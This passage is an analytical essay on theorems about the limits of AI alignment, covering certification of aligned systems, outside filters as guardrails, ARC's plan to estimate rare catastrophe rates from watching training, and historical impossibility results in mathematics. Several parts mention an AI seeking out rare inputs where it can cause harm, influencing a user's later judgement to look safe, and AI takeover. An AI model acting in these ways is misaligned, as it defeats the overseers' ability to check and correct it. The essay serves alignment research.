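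Developers could instead use a filter as capable as the model, but then they would have to align the filter. Ball and colleagues make this objection to the plan to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail. If the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it guards, they don't see why anyone would use the untrusted system. They favour examining the model's internal workings, but they haven't proved that this would succeed, only that filters outside the model can fail.

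Other results concern certificates, which would guarantee that a system is aligned. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no checking procedure can have all of the following properties when alignment means behaving well on every possible input:

- **Soundness:** it never approves a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it never rejects an aligned one.
- **Tractability:** it finishes in a reasonable time.

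A checker can combine any two of soundness, completeness and speed. One that approves everything is complete and fast. One that works through every case can be sound and complete, but may take exponential time. One that certifies behaviour over a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast.

Agarwal illustrates the problem with a simple system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for every number outside the narrow gap between those thresholds. A checker that never tests a number in that gap can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one.

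But the checker has the definition of "aligned" here, so it can query the system at 0.05. That one query separates every aligned system from every misaligned one, except for a system whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that after *n* queries a sound checker may still reject aligned systems across a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. This proof places the boundary of alignment in the largest gap between the queries, which is a reasonable model only of developers who don't know where the danger lies.

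This part of the argument also assumes that the checker learns about a system only by running it. A checker that could read the threshold directly wouldn't need to run the system. Agarwal's own example of a real guarantee is a sorting algorithm, which people trust because a proof covers every possible list. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends a similar argument to systems that modify themselves. It also defines a checker as judging only from a finite sample of behaviour, so it doesn't rule out proofs about a system's code.

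Agarwal has a separate argument about checkers that read the code. No procedure can check every program that a fully general computer could run, and checking neural networks is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for all of them. Agarwal notes that the first limit doesn't apply to today's language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. The second does apply, but developers need only one useful system that passes. They would still have to define alignment precisely enough for a checker to use, and nobody has done that for a general-purpose AI.

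### Five proofs that alignment is impossible

Yao claims far more. Each of the five proofs in *The Alignment Trap* would, if sound, rule out alignment by itself.

The strongest of these results is Yao's proof that it is hard to check whether a system is perfectly safe or fails on a tiny share of its inputs. If the inputs are *m* bits long, the proof works only for tolerated failure rates below 2^−m, which is less than one failure among all possible inputs. Yao believes that society will demand failure rates below one in a billion from very capable AI, and that for complex systems this requirement falls well within the range where checking is hard.

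The proof doesn't show that a required failure rate of one in a billion is impractical to check. With 29-bit inputs, that rate lies in the hard region, but there are only about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer could test them all. With 100-bit inputs, the hard region begins at about one in 10^30, so the proof doesn't apply to a requirement of one in a billion. Developers could check that requirement by testing randomly chosen inputs, and about three billion tests without a failure would give them 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in a billion.

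Random tests have a serious weakness because a capable AI may seek out the rare situations in which it can cause harm. Yao fairly uses this point to defend worst-case analysis, but the defence needs a different theorem. This one measures safety by the share of inputs that lead to harm, and a low share gives little protection against an AI that looks for those inputs.

Yao also argues that the safe settings of a network's parameters take up no volume, so training would never hit one. But the proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters, which means that a network with some margin to spare stays safe under any small enough change. The safe settings around such a network therefore do take up volume. In Yao's own illustration, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372 percent) met the safety limit, whereas a random sample would practically never include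 a safe policy if safe policies took up no volume.

One argument that AI can't learn safety from data relies on this zero-volume premise, so it fails too. Another is that an AI would need millions of real-world samples to learn about a one-in-a-million disaster. But people can describe or simulate disasters that have never happened, as they do when training pilots.

Another argument, from Yao, counts possible behaviours, but a behaviour can be extremely rare among them and still be easy to find. There are 65,536 ways to give a yes-or-no answer to every four-bit input, and Yao assumes that only one of them is safe. The safe share shrinks extremely fast as the inputs get longer. But only one of the 65,536 correctly reports whether a four-bit number is even, and any programmer can write it.

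Yao's remaining claims are that safety rules contain too much information for a network to store, and that training for ability generally works against safety. Either claim might be true of some systems, but Yao supports both with only short informal arguments.

The paper also includes a theorem that, for any list of alignment techniques, some system defeats them all. But no system can defeat the technique of replacing it with one that does nothing. This suggests a quick test for any proof that alignment is impossible. A valid proof has to use the requirement that the resulting system be useful, since people can always avoid misaligned AI by not building anything capable.

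### Guarantees and ordinary requirements

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence cites both Agarwal and Yao and argues that no one can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. He thinks worst-case analysis suits this question because a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases. His claim is weaker than his title suggests. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that worst-case results don't make every system hard to verify.

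He may well be right, but developers could avoid an AI takeover without such a guarantee. Großmann objects to settling for approximate alignment because rare failures add up. An AI that can copy itself could also spread a single failure widely, and competition may favour systems that drift away from what people intended. In Yao's example, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 11.6 days.

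About 31 failures a year might be tolerable if someone notices each one and can undo it, but clearly not if any of them could be a takeover. Yao estimates that commercial aviation is about 99.9999 percent safe, well short of the standard he expects for AI. People fly anyway, without a proof that covers every flight. But the aviation industry learned from its crashes, and Yao objects that nobody can learn from an existential failure. None of the theorems settles whether the first serious AI failures would be small enough to learn from.

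Großmann also argues that "human values" don't define a single target, because people disagree and change their minds, perhaps partly because of AI. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to promote human values in general. It matters less for the modest standard of preventing a takeover and keeping most of the benefits, since people who disagree about nearly everything else could agree on that.

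The table sets out what each of the main results requires and how developers might get round it:

| Requirement | Assumption behind the impossibility | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what a person wants by watching them | The AI has only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations | Add assumptions about how people plan and make mistakes |
| Get honest answers from an AI that earns the highest possible score | The evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training | Remove those mistakes, or reward something other than agreement |
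| Be certain that training produces an honest AI | Feedback depends only on behaviour, and training doesn't favour honesty | Give feedback on the AI's internals, or find a training method that favours honesty |
| Block all harmful requests with a cheap outside filter | Standard cryptography is secure, and the model may be contrived | Use the model's internals, or a filter as capable as the model |
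| Approve every aligned system and no misaligned one, quickly | The system must behave well on all inputs | Reject some good systems, or limit the inputs |
| Detect failure rates below 2^−m | The system may be as hard to check as possible | Tolerate a higher rate, or build systems that are easy to check |

### Watching a network learn

Several of these workarounds depend on reading a network's internals, which may also be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that, with any realistic amount of computing, studying its code would reveal no more than running it. If a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were scrambled this way, inspecting them would reveal no more than testing the network from outside.

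ARC has built its current programme around this possibility. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), whose author speaks only for himself, accepts that analysing finished weights could be hopeless in the worst case. He proposes to watch training instead and record each new piece of structure as it appears. If a model learned a chemical fact that no human knows, the same fact would go into the calculations used to oversee it. The overseer would then know whatever the model knew, which none of the graders in ARC's 2021 report could do.

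The overseer would use this record to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Ordinary testing can't provide this estimate when failures are very rare. A model that does something catastrophic on one input in a billion has a 99.9 percent chance of passing a million random tests.

ARC's plan to replace testing relies on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any type of network and any level of precision, there is a way to estimate average behaviour from the weights that works at least as well as running the network on random inputs. In the basic version, accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights. ARC already has a method that beats sampling for one simple type of network, the multilayer perceptron. The method starts with statistics of the inputs, such as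 their average and spread, and calculates how each layer changes them until it reaches the output.

ARC calls an estimate like this mechanistic, which roughly means that it is made without assuming unseen behaviour will resemble what has already been seen. In the essay's example, you want to know what share of the numbers below 2^30, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. You check 1,000 of them and find that 520 do, so sampling gives an estimate of 52 percent. A mechanistic estimate might instead start from the presumption that half of all numbers do and that checking one number gives no evidence about the others. Adding the 520 you found to half of the unchecked numbers then gives 50.000002 percent, which is much closer to the truth.

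Presumptions like these can be wrong. When the essay appeared, nobody had proved that the numbers behave independently in this way, though the author says the Riemann hypothesis would imply that they do.

Similar presumptions will often fail for a trained network, because training makes it very different from a random one. ARC expects that whenever a system does something that is extremely unlikely under a simple estimate, some structure explains it, and that knowing the structure would let someone correct the estimate. ARC therefore wants a record of training.

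The author acknowledges that much remains unsolved. He has no exact definition of "mechanistic". ARC has no general way to describe the structure in a network or to use such a description, and it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. He says that continued failure to find good examples "will be a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about these inputs from samples because nobody has trained the outside world to look safe, though someone could still tamper with the data.

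Another hope is to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, for example by hacking a camera. One researcher writes that nobody has managed to turn this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to say how it would work.

He thinks the most neglected part of the programme is choosing what to align the AI to. Developers would need a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or the state of the world. He would like an AI that makes the world better in the user's later judgement without influencing the user to judge it favourably, and he considers it a real technical problem to tell whether an AI has improved the world or influenced the user. The theorem about training on behaviour might therefore not apply to ARC's approach while the evaluator gap still does. Even a perfect estimate of how often a model causes a catastrophe depends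 on a definition of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is whatever the user would later call one, the model could lower the estimate by changing what the user will think.

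## What long runs of failure turned out to mean in other fields

Mathematicians and computer scientists have often failed at a problem for a long time without knowing why. They can now explain the failures on many of their oldest problems. Some were impossible to solve, and others needed a method that nobody had yet found.

### Failures that came from a real impossibility

By 1545, Italian mathematicians had found formulas for solving equations whose highest power is x³ or x⁴. Like the quadratic formula taught in school, these use only the equation's coefficients, ordinary arithmetic and roots. For almost three centuries nobody found one for quintics, equations whose highest power is x⁵. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula works for all quintics.

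About 50 years earlier, Joseph-Louis Lagrange had asked why the older methods worked and found that they all turn an equation into an easier helper equation. A cubic leads to a quadratic and a quartic leads to a cubic, but the same approach turns a quintic into an equation of degree six, which is harder than the original. This was much better evidence of an obstruction than another failed formula would have been. The impossibility is also narrow. Some quintics, such as x⁵ = 2, are easy to solve, and a computer can approximate the solutions of any quintic to any desired accuracy.

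Voting has a similar history. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, but a fault in one voting rule didn't prove anything about the others. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow listed conditions for a fair rule. It should accept any set of rankings and place A above B if every voter does. Its ranking of A against B should depend only on how voters rank those two, and no single voter should always get their way. Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options meets all these conditions. Relaxing one of them may therefore make a rule possible. For instance, majority voting produces no cycles if it only has to accept rankings in which the options run from left to right and everyone prefers options nearer their favourite.

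Computers that share a database have to agree on things such as whether a payment went through. In the simplest version of the problem, they must all settle on 0 or 1. Every message arrives eventually, but it may take any length of time, and one computer may stop without warning. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), researchers had argued about this kind of problem for five to ten years, and could already solve it when the computers worked in step. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of distributed consensus with one faulty process* proved that when the computers don't work in step, every method can run forever without reaching a decision.

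The other computers can't distinguish a stopped computer from a slow one. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) gives a short version of the proof. Any method that works when nothing breaks can reach a state in which one computer could settle the result either way by itself. If that computer stops responding, the others have to decide without it, but they can't detect whether it has already chosen the opposite result.

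Engineers got round the theorem by weakening only the guarantee that the computers finish, while keeping the guarantee that working computers never reach conflicting decisions. Michael Ben-Or and Michael Rabin let the computers make random choices. The computers could still run forever without deciding, but the probability of that is zero. If each round had an even chance of breaking the deadlock, the chance of still being stuck after 30 rounds would be below one in a billion. Brooker (2014), in *Distributed Consensus*, calls this "beating impossibility with probability one". Lynch and two colleagues instead designed methods guaranteed to finish only if messages arrive on time.

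Lynch noticed that most developers keep trying even after someone proves their task impossible. She didn't think they were being obstinate, because their goals usually have some flexibility. One team believed their system gave a certain guarantee, then learned that the guarantee was impossible. They continued the project and made their claims more precise.

### Working on both answers in turn

Lynch counted more than 100 impossibility proofs in distributed computing, and wrote that she had guessed wrong about half the time which way a result would go. She therefore advised researchers to alternate between working on an algorithm until they get stuck and trying to prove that none exists. Christiano works on alignment in much the same way, alternating between proposing methods and coming up with stories about how they could fail.

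Switching between looking for a solution and trying to prove that none exists helps because a failed attempt at one can contribute to the other. Lynch and her colleagues guessed that a solution existed when they began the work that led to the 1985 impossibility theorem, and the proof grew out of a counterexample to one of their attempts.

By contrast, failed attempts to prove something impossible led Lynch and others to a way of doing it. They were studying programs that take turns using a resource and coordinate through one shared variable, and they wanted to know how many values the variable needs if every program is to get a turn. With *n* programs, fewer than *n* values seemed very unlikely to be enough, since each program couldn't then record its presence. Every attempted proof failed, but by examining why, the researchers worked out what features a successful algorithm would need. They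 then found one that used only about *n*/2 values. It wasn't practical, but it showed that their conjecture was false.

A failed method is most useful when someone asks whether the reason it failed applies to every other method. People who work only on solutions, or only on objections, are likely to miss much of what they could learn from their failures.

### Failures that came from the methods

The early AI researchers in Arbital's burglar-alarm example were struggling with a limit of ordinary logic, in which a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Once a program has inferred a burglar from a ringing alarm, news of an earthquake can't change that. Around 1980, researchers designed several "non-monotonic" logics that allow exceptions. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott tried three of them on a simple story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. All three logics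 allowed for the man's death, but they also allowed the gun to unload itself during the wait. The three logics had different designs but failed on the same example, much as different alignment proposals seem to.

These logics did not reliably distinguish causes from signs. An earthquake sets off an alarm, and an alarm is a sign of a burglar. A program that treats both as simple if-then rules can infer a burglar from an earthquake.

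Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl set out in a 1988 book, distinguish causes from signs. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes each happen independently on one night in 1,000, and an alarm rings whenever either happens and at no other time. A ringing alarm then makes a burglary about 50 percent likely. When you hear there was an earthquake, the probability falls back to 0.1 percent, and nobody has to write a rule about exceptions. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts needs more than a billion numbers, but a network in which each fact has at most three direct causes needs no more than 240. The repeated failures had come from something the designs shared, and logicians later repaired their own systems too, partly by representing causes.

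### Barriers that rule out kinds of proof

Complexity theorists have gone further than most fields in explaining their own failures. Their most famous open problem is whether P equals NP, which roughly asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Most experts think P and NP are different, and three "barriers" help explain why nobody has proved it:

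- **Relativisation (1975).** Imagine giving every computer a device that instantly answers certain hard questions. With one such device P equals NP, and with another it doesn't. An argument that works equally well with any device therefore can't settle the question.
- **Natural proofs (1990s).** Many proofs look for an easily checked property that most functions have and that no easily computed function has. A test for such a property would also break strong codes, so if those codes are secure, this kind of proof can't work.
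- **Algebrisation (2008).** Some proofs get round relativisation by turning logical formulas into polynomials. This barrier extends the argument about devices to cover them.

Each barrier rules out a class of proofs, but none makes it less likely that P and NP differ. Similarly, someone could show that every alignment method of a certain kind fails and still leave open whether alignment is possible.

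In November 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the claim that P and NP differ. The result concerns two quantities with nearly identical formulas. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each has about 2.4 billion billion terms when written out in full. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the new proofs show that none exists for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound as 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations for an *n*-by-*n* table, which grows faster than any power of *n*.

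Both proofs seem to have avoided the barriers instead of disproving them. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) says that both end in a diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson thinks this gets them past the natural proofs barrier. It was also unclear how far that barrier applied to algebra, because researchers had shown that suitable tests exist for easily computed polynomials with small coefficients. Aaronson expected there to be an explanation of how the proofs avoid an algebraic form of relativisation, but he couldn't yet give one. A reader asked whether such a barrier exists.

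The proofs also show that experts can misjudge what a solution will need. Since about 2000, a research programme called geometric complexity theory had aimed to separate the permanent from the determinant with advanced algebraic geometry. Fortnow says Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of that geometry. The proof splits the problem into two cases and handles one by diagonalization and the other by an argument about matrix rank.

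Fortnow thinks P versus NP is still far out of reach and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He points out that a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm. One reader replied that someone could have said much the same a few hundred years ago about the best way to stack spheres, where a proof has to rule out every other arrangement, but mathematicians eventually found one.

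### Both kinds of failure in one record

Work on multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, shows that a single run of failures can have both causes. The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and researchers have been lowering the exponent since 1969. Bill Gasarch reports in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the exponent stood at 2.37117 in August 2026 and that OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that any method built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

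Many researchers had hoped to reach an exponent of 2. While the record was stuck near 2.37, those aiming for 2.3 lacked the right method and those aiming for 2 with ordinary arithmetic were attempting the impossible, but their failures would have looked exactly alike. Failed alignment proposals could look alike for the same reason if the worst-case standard is impossible to meet but a more modest one is possible.

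Gasarch had been ready to believe that 2.25 was the limit if nobody improved on it for about 35 days, but he had never considered that someone might prove it. He compares this with the ancient problem of dividing any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. People long "knew" this was impossible, although they had no proof and no idea what one would look like. They were right, but a similar feeling about alignment would be weak evidence of an obstruction, because people also feel this way about problems that somebody later solves.

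### Two old problems with opposite answers

In late 2026, AI systems settled two problems that had been unsolved for decades. They proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, and disproved the conjecture that every suitable transformation of an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of it in place.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. These chances give an estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number, and the hypothesis limits the error to roughly the square root of that number. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The error is about 130, well below the square root of a million, 1,000.

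The other conjecture is the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate a ball, the line through its axis stays where it is. In any space with finitely many dimensions, if you allow complex numbers, every linear transformation keeps at least one line in place like this. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. The question was whether every bounded transformation (one that can't stretch things without limit) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

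Nobody could have told which conjecture was true from how long people had failed to prove each one, or from how many proofs had failed. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that new "proofs" of the hypothesis appear every year and that almost all are wrong, although the hypothesis itself is true.

Other evidence about the Riemann hypothesis was more useful than the failed attempts to prove it. The hypothesis predicts that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Computers had checked trillions of these zeros and found them all on the line. Mathematicians had also proved that at least two-fifths of all the zeros lie there, and that a close relative of the hypothesis in another part of algebra is true. The computer checks alone would have been weaker evidence than they look, because a pattern can hold in every case checked and still fail later. For example,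 the usual estimate of the number of primes is too high in every range anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The smallest known case is near 10^316, far beyond any direct count.

The evidence on the invariant subspace conjecture was mixed. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that mathematicians proved it for one class of transformations in 1954 and a wider one in 1973. Both classes are closely related to transformations that behave much like finite-dimensional ones, so the proofs covered the easiest cases. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, but experts still disagreed about Hilbert spaces. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the conjecture in 2013 and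 withdrew it after someone found a gap. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) lists two papers from 2023, one by Enflo, that also claimed to prove it. The new counterexample contradicts both.

The answers to closely related problems would therefore have been a better guide than the length of the record of failure. A statement closely related to the Riemann hypothesis was true, and one closely related to the invariant subspace conjecture was false. The last partial results before each solution also suggested the correct answer. In October 2026 *Quanta* reported an AI proof that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the predicted line. Earlier proofs had allowed distances of almost 1/2. The same month, OpenAI found a counterexample to a stronger version of the invariant subspace conjecture. But it is easy to pick out the right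 clues once you know the answers, and these are only two cases.

Unproved assumptions in complexity theory are another example. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow listed several that nobody was likely to disprove soon, which he took as a sign that the problems were extremely hard. One was the strong exponential-time hypothesis, under which some logic puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying every combination. Another was the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to approximate even slightly better than known methods do. Ten years later, AI systems refuted the hypothesis and proved the conjecture.

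The refutation may have little practical effect. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the solvers people already use. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ fell only from 97 to 95 percent, then rose to 96 after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

Most attempts on hard problems also fail, even those by very capable systems. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that these were under 10 percent of the problems the company's AI had tried, so it must have tried more than 3,700. Its failure on any one of them was very little evidence that the problem had no solution.

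### How far the comparison applies to alignment

Alignment researchers can use some of the same clues. Lagrange's explanation of why the old methods stopped working was more informative than the number of failed formulas. Similarly, an explanation of why many alignment methods fail would be more informative than a count of the failures. Partial successes matter most when they cover cases that contain the suspected difficulty. Training methods that work on systems people can easily check may be like the early theorems about invariant subspaces, which covered the cases most like finite-dimensional ones.

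The comparison is weaker because nobody has stated the alignment problem precisely. Lynch says that early papers on sharing a resource each seemed to solve a slightly different problem, which made them hard to compare. Researchers had to define the problem carefully before they could prove even a simple impossibility result, and small changes in the definition could reverse the answer. Lynch and two colleagues proved that certain reliable messaging systems are impossible if there is a limit on how many packets each message needs in the best case. The limit looked like a technicality, but other researchers dropped it and found a system that works, though it gets slower with every message. The existing theorems about alignment are just as sensitive to their assumptions, and each covers only part of the problem.

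A precise statement also lets people recognise a solution. The audit of the invariant subspace counterexample checked the proof with three separate programs and confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert space. Alignment has no precise statement of this kind, so AI systems that are very good at producing proofs can't yet settle it this way.

Alignment may be easier in one respect, because developers don't need a perfect solution. They could give up the less important guarantee, as engineers did to get around the 1985 theorem. An AI that sometimes stops, but never acts against its developers, might be an acceptable compromise if it still did enough useful work to compete.

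But mathematicians can keep trying after many failures. When Gallardo and Cowen's proof turned out to have a gap, they withdrew it, and Gallardo went on to become a leading specialist on the problem. A failed attempt to align a very powerful AI might leave nobody able to try again. Developers can try repeatedly on weaker systems, but those may lack the abilities that cause the worst failures.
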